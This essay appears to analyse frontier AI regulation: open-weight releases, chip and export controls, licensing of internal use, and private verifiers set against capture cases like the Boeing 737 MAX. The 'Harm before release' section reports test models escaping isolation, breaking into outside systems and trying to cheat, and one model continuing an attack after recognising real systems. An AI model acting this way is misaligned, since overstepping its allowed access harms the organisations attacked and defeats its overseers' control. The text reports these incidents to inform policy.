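Restricting open models would reduce outside scrutiny, because any university can study their internals without the developer's permission, while auditors of closed models have to negotiate for the weights. Open models also create competition. The hiring tool's vendor could run one on its own servers, perhaps for less money. A government order to another company could not then shut the tool down overnight, as one did to products built on Fable.

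Defenders sometimes need open-weight models as well. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to the blog Notes by Lex (2026), Hugging Face couldn't use the leading commercial models in its response because of their safety guardrails.

These are good reasons not to restrict most open models. They are weaker for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because its developer can give researchers supervised access to the weights, and give verified defenders a version with fewer filters, without publishing the model. A sensible rule would prohibit publication above a fixed level of risk. Below that level, it would allow publication unless retraining by experts brings out a catastrophic ability that existing open models lack.

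### Control through markets and chips

A government can't inspect a laboratory in another country without permission, but it can decide who sells in its own market. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. If European customers supplied a fifth of the invented developer's $550 million in yearly revenue, losing them would cost it $110 million a year, far more than the maximum fine of about $17 million. The threat of losing market access doesn't work on a developer that earns nothing in Europe, including a foreign one that only posts its weights online.

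Governments can also control AI through the supply of chips. Belfield proposes an agreement under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their oversight of frontier AI. He argues that the chip supply would be easier to control than nuclear equipment because fewer companies are involved. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled nuclear items he considers, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips.

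Making access to American chips conditional on inspections would work best on countries that want the chips and can get them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that American export controls on chips have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. Since China already can't buy the best chips freely, the threat of losing access gives it less reason to accept foreign inspectors. Cloud providers can also refuse foreign customers, but a developer can look for chips in a country whose providers screen customers less strictly.

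### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to a list of technologies that companies may export only with permission or not at all. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

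If a Chinese company had built the 400-billion-parameter model using a listed technology, its treatment would depend on how foreigners got it.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| On servers abroad | Covered |
| As newly published weights | Covered, with a simplified licence |
| As weights that are already public | Exempt |

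The exemption for open-source releases covers only technology that is already public, so a new release may still need a licence. This lets Beijing refuse a release before it becomes public, after which no government could recall it. Its first decisions appear permissive. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing within a week.

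Unlike the American order against Fable, the draft doesn't treat a foreigner's use of an online model as an export. China's approach fits the technology better, since a company that provides online access can still withdraw it. But other governments couldn't treat a Chinese export licence as proof that a model is safe. The commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as autonomous malicious software, but much of the draft concerns China's own data and security.

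### When one country refuses a model

Suppose Country A refuses a model a licence and Country B grants one. If the developer hosts the model, Country A can order the developer to block local users, though some will disguise their location. A company in Country B might build a hiring tool on the model and sell it in Country A, so Country A's legislators would have to specify whether a refusal covers products that contain the model. If the developer publishes the weights in Country B, Country A's refusal will have almost no effect.

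How much this matters depends on the harm. If the hiring tool discriminates, A can still protect its own applicants by regulating domestic employers, but it can't protect itself from an epidemic that someone starts in B. Suppose five countries have frontier developers, each country has a 60% chance of refusing a dangerous model, and approval by any one of them is enough to release it. If their decisions were independent, all five would refuse it only about 8% of the time. They would probably see much of the same evidence, which would raise that figure.

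Mutual recognition means one country accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it. This would spare developers duplicate tests and help authorities that have few experts. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that the EU still plans to expand its own capacity to evaluate models by 2027.

To rely on each other's work, authorities would need common tests and pass marks, similar standards for auditors, and a legal way to share confidential results. They would also have to tell each other quickly about incidents and suspensions. Each would want to keep the right to block a model in an emergency. Belfield's proposed agency would harmonise national rules and check that countries followed them.

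Regulators can accept each other's evidence more easily than each other's decisions. American and European regulators already rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but each still decides which drugs to approve. AI authorities could likewise accept a foreign test of whether a model helps with pathogens and still make their own decisions on release. Even China and Western countries might share a few such tests, although neither side would accept the other's rules on political content. AsiaOne reports that in September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents, a much more modest step than sharing tests.

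### Harm before release

A model can do harm before its developer offers it to anyone, because employees may already have connected it to tools, computer systems and other agents. This was a prediction until two disclosures in 2026 described actual break-ins.

During internal tests of hacking ability in July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity. OpenAI reports that the agents were largely trying to cheat, and that 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

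OpenAI did not stop the tests at the first signs of trouble. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 22 days later.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs found six in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure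 of the models' values. That is partly convincing, but one model continued its attack after recognising that the system was real, whereas an unreleased research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

A release licence would not have covered the research models, since nobody had asked to release them. Requiring one could even increase this kind of danger, because an authority that wants to know what a model can do will ask for it to be tested with the safeguards off. Developers therefore need to contain these tests as carefully as they would protect a public product.

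### The EU's planned investigations

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily but that the AI Office considered these insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

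The legal dispute is about the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Legal experts argue that the exemption covers both companies' tests. Bloomberg's sources reply that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission because neither company had intended to test its agents on the real systems they reached.

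The Commission's case is probably stronger for models already on sale. OpenAI reports that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July incident, and the company had begun releasing GPT-5.6 in June. If the model was on the EU market by the time of the incident, testing it then was no longer testing "before" release. The research model is a much harder case. If the exemption covers it, a company could avoid the Act's duties for its most dangerous model by never selling it, which would be a serious gap in a law meant to address loss of control.

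### Rules for internal use

American laws and bills deal with internal use more directly.

| Law or proposal | Treatment of internal use |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Illinois's act | Large developers must also have a yearly audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Large developers must test models and use the results to decide on internal use; the government can suspend it |
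| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators test models before internal use |
| ControlAI's plan | Developers need a licence to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP |

The enacted laws require developers to disclose information but not to get permission, and the disclosure requirements have gaps. Under California's law, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore might not have had to report the July break-ins under that law.

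A licence for training or internal use would let an authority set conditions before a model had access to anything. For the invented model, these could include isolation that outsiders have tried to break, continuous monitoring, and a rule that staff must stop a test if an agent reaches a system outside the test. Such a rule might have ended OpenAI's tests in June. Belfield compares approval of training runs with the permission regulators require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

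It would make more sense to license a developer's facility, as governments do with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, than to license every experiment. A large developer runs too many experiments for that to work, and often changes them within hours. Under a facility licence, the developer could run any experiment within the approved limits, but would need new permission to give a model internet access or control over the company's training systems. Without some rule on internal use, a strict release licence would give developers a reason to keep their strongest models inside the company, where fewer outsiders could examine them.

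## Who does the checking: agencies, private verifiers and capture

The effectiveness of rules on training, internal use and release depends on the people who check whether developers follow them. A government can employ the checkers itself, let developers hire auditors, or license private verifiers and require developers to use one.

| | Government evaluators | Auditors hired by the developer | Licensed private verifiers |
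|---|---|---|---|
| Example | SAFE AI Act draft | Illinois's yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, for the largest developers |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The developer | The developer |
| Who chooses the checker | The agency | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence |
| Who sees the findings | The agency, and the public if the agency publishes them | The developer; others get a redacted copy | The developer and the regulator at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy |
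| Who answers for a miss | Officials, to the legislature | The auditor, mainly by losing clients | The verifier, by losing its licence |

Government evaluators can give a developer bad news without losing a client, but they may still not look very hard. On New York City's bias audits, for example, city officials found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17.

Auditors hired by the developer are the easiest to arrange, and the companies in the White House accord will use them. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act also requires them for large developers. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, but a developer can still replace an auditor it finds too strict. The text is inconsistent about who sees the full report. Under one clause, officials receive a redacted copy, but under another, the responsible Commerce Department official receives an unredacted copy of anything the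 developer redacts before publishing.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

Licensed verifiers, which only very large developers would need, would assess the adequacy of a company's precautions, including those for internal use.

A would-be verifier would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. As the U.S. House of Representatives bill sets out, the plan must cover:

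- the benchmarks, metrics and methods the applicant will use to assess a developer
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them
- how its methods will keep up with changes in the technology
- its subcontractors and the technical qualifications of its staff

The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. Verifiers would have to report their funding and revenue, and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. But verifiers' fees come from AI developers, so independence can't mean taking no money from the industry, and the text leaves it to the Under Secretary to define the term.

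Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has grown enough to need a verifier, and the verifier delivers its report on 1 March. The developer has until 15 March to describe what it will fix. The verifier then has a week to give an opinion on whether those fixes are enough. By 31 March the developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. The verifier delivers a new report at least every six months. If it learns between reports that a finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a verifier's findings.

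Under the text, a developer faces a fine for failing to reply to its verifier, but not for replying that it will change nothing. If it gave that reply, the Under Secretary would have an expert opinion that the precautions are inadequate but little power to act on it unless the danger was imminent.

### Losing the licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence on finding that its plan was materially misleading, that it had departed from the plan seriously enough to impair its work, that it had lost its independence or broken its other duties under the bill, or that new technology had made its methods obsolete.

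The most unusual ground is that models the verifier approved did not acceptably mitigate catastrophic risk. The verifier has a defence if it reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure happened because the developer didn't make them.

Suppose the verifier reports that requests in rare languages get past the model's filters, and recommends a fix that would work. The developer delays the fix, and someone uses the gap to get help with a pathogen. The verifier keeps its licence, but would lose it if it had never tested rare languages or if its recommended fix would have failed.

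This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, although it also rewards them for listing every conceivable weakness. A report with 200 recommendations protects the verifier better than one with five, but makes it easier for the developer to overlook the most important one.

A bigger difficulty is that catastrophes are rare. If a lax verifier lets through a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, there is about a 90% chance that nothing will happen for ten years. The Under Secretary can find that a model's safeguards are inadequate before a disaster happens, but only if somebody repeats the verifier's work. Without repeat checks, revocation on this ground would mostly come after the harm that verifiers were supposed to prevent.

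Victims couldn't make up for this by suing, because a licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The immunity is practical because no small firm could insure itself against billions of dollars in damages, but it means that a merely careless verifier would risk only its licence and reputation.

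Trahan's revised bill, announced in November, still relies on private verifiers. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, has not formally joined the new one. The most important change for verification is that it leaves stronger state laws in place, so a state that considers the verifiers too lenient could require stricter checks.

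### The case for competing verifiers

The scheme is a version of "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed for AI in April 2023. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome, such as a tolerable level of catastrophic risk. Licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve it, and companies must hire one of them.

Fathom, a nonprofit that has developed and promoted independent verification, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It says competing verifiers can improve their tests without waiting for a legislature, and the government can remove those whose work proves inadequate. Fathom is clearly attached to its own idea, though it takes no corporate donations. It wants the July bill to be changed in one substantial way, to give the government more power to make companies close gaps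 before a catastrophe is imminent.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also argues that verifiers could recruit engineers from AI companies, experts from government safety institutes and veterans of the insurance industry. He thinks reputation would keep verifiers honest, because no developer wants one that is known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more.

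The argument is weakest here. A thorough verifier may well be slower and more expensive than a careless one, so a developer that avoids slow, expensive verifiers may be avoiding the good ones. Competition improves a service when the buyer wants quality. A developer wants some quality, since it doesn't want to cause a disaster, but it also wants to release its model on time. The licence, more than competition, therefore has to keep standards up.

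The market would also be very small. One of the bill's sponsors describes its targets as a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). If five developers need a verifier and three verifiers share the work, losing one client could cost a verifier half its income or more.

### The case for starting with government

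Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to do the checking at first. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet and that one will take time to develop. It says the government could gradually hand work over to approved private firms as the market matures, but should always keep the authority to act when they fail. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) calls the July bill better than the earlier draft but still in need of major revision.

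The timing rules in the July text lend some support to ARI's argument. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take clients. If no applicant qualified, the duty to use one would never begin. If only one qualified, the Under Secretary would find it hard to revoke its licence. Under the bill, however, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of verifiers, their independence and whether they can meet demand.

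A private scheme also needs a strong public office to judge the applicants' plans. The July text creates the Under Secretary's post in one line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would fill it without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. Within 180 days of enactment, the new office would have to write the rules for safety frameworks and for licensing verifiers, define which changes to a model are substantial, and set up confidential incident-reporting systems. The bill authorises no budget for this and no special pay to attract experts, and the fees it allows may cover only the cost of registering developers.

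King notes that the more generous earlier draft gave a role in the verifier scheme to CAISI, the government's existing AI testing centre, and authorised $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029. King would keep CAISI out of regulation but have Congress invest heavily in its ability to develop tests. That is compatible with ARI's position, since under both approaches the government needs people who can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

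### How much the agencies can check

The American centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, calls the centre "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

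The European and British bodies are bigger. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on research funding and industrial policy instead of testing models. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff that year. It is the best equipped of the three to examine a frontier model, but it has no power to make a developer hand one over.

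OpenAI released major models in both July and September 2026, so a new model every three months is a reasonable guess for a leading developer. If six companies kept up that pace, they would release 24 models a year. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a limited audit at $300,000 to $600,000, so auditing all 24 would cost $7.2 million to $14.4 million a year. The American centre would have to spend most or all of its $10 million on the least thorough kind of audit, leaving little or nothing for studying foreign models or developing better tests. The British budget could easily cover these audits, though the shortage of qualified people would remain.

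These amounts are small for a government and tiny compared with what developers spend. Before it grew, the hypothetical developer was spending about $2 billion a year, some 200 times the American centre's budget. A 1% levy on that one company's spending would have tripled the centre's budget.

More money wouldn't make the centre independent. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer coordination may be useful in an emergency, but staff who answer to a president's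 advisers may find it awkward to report that a model is dangerous when the president has just praised its developer.

### What capture is

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without bribes, for example when an official hopes for a job at a developer, relies on its engineers to explain the technology, or hears from its lobbyists far more often than from the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

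Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in 2014. A critic who alleges capture must show that regulation has repeatedly shifted from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry caused the shift. The test is useful because weak rules can also result from ignorance, a small budget or honest disagreement. Political control of the kind reported at CAISI is a separate problem, although a company with friends in the White House could use it to capture the centre.

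### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let employees of aircraft makers carry out some of its safety checks, because it can't afford enough engineers to do them all. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed these employees and dealt with them directly. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the company chose them and they reported to its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them.

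The MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Faulty signals set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In 2020 a House committee reported on its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In an internal 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

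Not all of this was capture. Boeing withheld information, but a deceived regulator isn't captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The FAA also had too few staff, which was a problem of capacity. But the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, once over protection of the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. These cases fit the definition much better, because the agency's experts had seen the danger and Boeing got their managers to set the advice aside.

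Delegation can also work. Large American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person, while flying many aircraft that company employees had helped to certify. Delegation becomes dangerous when the regulator can no longer check the work. In late 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and barred their managers from interfering with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reforms had made retaliation against these employees harder but still possible.

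The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be more independent than Boeing's employees, because they would work for a separate organisation, and the government and the developer would receive their findings at the same time. However, the developer would still choose them, and an Under Secretary with a small staff would struggle, as the FAA did, to know what they had missed.

### When companies pay their own auditors

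The strongest evidence on private verifiers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories and published the results in 2013. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

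For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the existing system to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

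The experiment tested these changes as a package, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than catastrophic risk. A second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney, whereas two honest teams might disagree about whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen. But the Gujarat auditors lied even though a second measurement could have exposed them. A verifier that relies mostly on judgement could more easily favour its client without lying.

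Credit ratings, which involve more judgement, provide further evidence. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. John Jiang and colleagues found in 2012 that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. When S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to about the level of Moody's.

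Competition seems to have made this worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained customers, the ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less useful for predicting defaults. Rating agencies didn't lose a government licence when their ratings proved wrong, as verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act. But the result suggests that competition for clients will lower standards in regulatory markets too, unless the threat of losing a licence is credible.

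### Safeguards

The Gujarat reforms would fit the FRONTIER Act fairly easily. The Under Secretary could keep a list of licensed verifiers, draw one at random for each very large developer, and pay it from a fund that all those developers pay into. Verifiers would then gain no clients by being lenient. If one verifier knew far more about biology than the others, the Under Secretary could still draw the lead verifier at random and have it subcontract the biology tests, which the July text allows.

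Developers would lose the right to choose their verifiers, which would remove most of the competition that Fathom and King value. Verifiers could instead compete for licences, or for a larger share of assignments if repeat checks showed that their work was accurate. The fund would need new authority from Congress. Someone would also have to set the fees, and a flat fee would encourage verifiers to skimp on checking the most complicated companies.

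Requiring verifiers to rotate is less convincing. The lead partner on the audit of an American public company must step aside after five years, and EU rules generally make listed companies change their audit firm after ten. A new firm brings a fresh perspective but knows less about the company. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company than later. A frontier developer's systems change so quickly that a verifier might spend much of a short term learning how they work. Rotating the lead assessor while keeping the rest of the team would preserve more of that knowledge.

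Public reports let outsiders notice a verifier that never finds anything wrong. Under the July text, officials who think a developer has cut too much from the public version can ask the Under Secretary to review the cuts. The full reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, which is reasonable for details of a weapons test. Publishing how often repeat checks had contradicted each verifier's findings would also help.

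The threat of a damaged reputation is a weak penalty on its own. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had one of the best reputations in its profession when it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid it $52 million the year before, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen gave up auditing public companies in 2002, which left four large firms. When prosecutors found in 2005 that one of these, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters, they settled instead of seeking a conviction, partly because they feared that another collapse would leave too few auditors. An official with only three AI verifiers to rely on would face the same problem when deciding whether to revoke a verifier's licence.

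Fines are easier to use, but the July text provides none for verifiers, even for knowingly misrepresenting their findings. If a verifier could save $1 million by skipping tests, and repeat checks would catch this one time in five, a fine would have to exceed $5 million to make skipping them unprofitable on average. A firm could survive a fine of that size, so officials would be more willing to impose it. Congress could allow such fines while keeping verifiers immune from ruinous lawsuits.
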